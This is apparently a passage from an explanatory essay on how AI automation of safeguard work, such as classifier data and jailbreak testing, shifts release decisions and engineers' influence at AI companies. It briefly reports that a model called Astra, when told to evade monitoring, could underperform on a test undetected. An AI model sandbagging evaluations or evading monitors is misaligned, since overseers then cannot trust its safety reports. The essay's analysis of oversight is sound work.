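AI already does part of the work that gives engineers their influence, such as writing training examples for Anthropic's classifiers and attacking OpenAI's rebuilt training environment. The likely effects on release decisions are partly inferred, because companies have only recently started to work this way.

Faster safeguard work should make short delays more common and long ones rarer. In the invented example, cutting the wait from three weeks to one reduces its cost from $60 million to $20 million, well below the expected loss. But AI may also speed up product development and make each week more valuable. The executive's decision therefore depends on whether engineers can shorten the wait faster than competition raises the cost of each week. If one week's delay cost $60 million, as much as the original three, the executive would launch without the safeguards.

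Automation may make the kind of refusal that Joseph described less effective. In 2024, an executive who wanted to break a rule needed a team to carry out the order, and any member could object. If AI agents do most of the work, fewer people have to agree, and a threat to resign matters less. Computing power, which executives allocate, may then replace engineers' labor as the scarce resource.

Human engineers would still have to decide whether the automated evidence was good enough. That judgement could become their main source of influence, but it could also become harder to make. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could do badly on a test without being detected, so a company that relies on similar models to check its safeguards also needs a way to check the models. An engineer who cannot reproduce a result may struggle to defend a delay or to explain why the company should trust a report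 that finds no problems.

Automation has not yet stopped safeguards from delaying releases. In November 2026, almost two months after meeting its goal for automated jailbreak testing, Anthropic disclosed that it had held back general releases because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. Finding weaknesses quickly did not ensure that engineers could fix them in time, or that the repaired system would block attackers without also blocking too many legitimate users.
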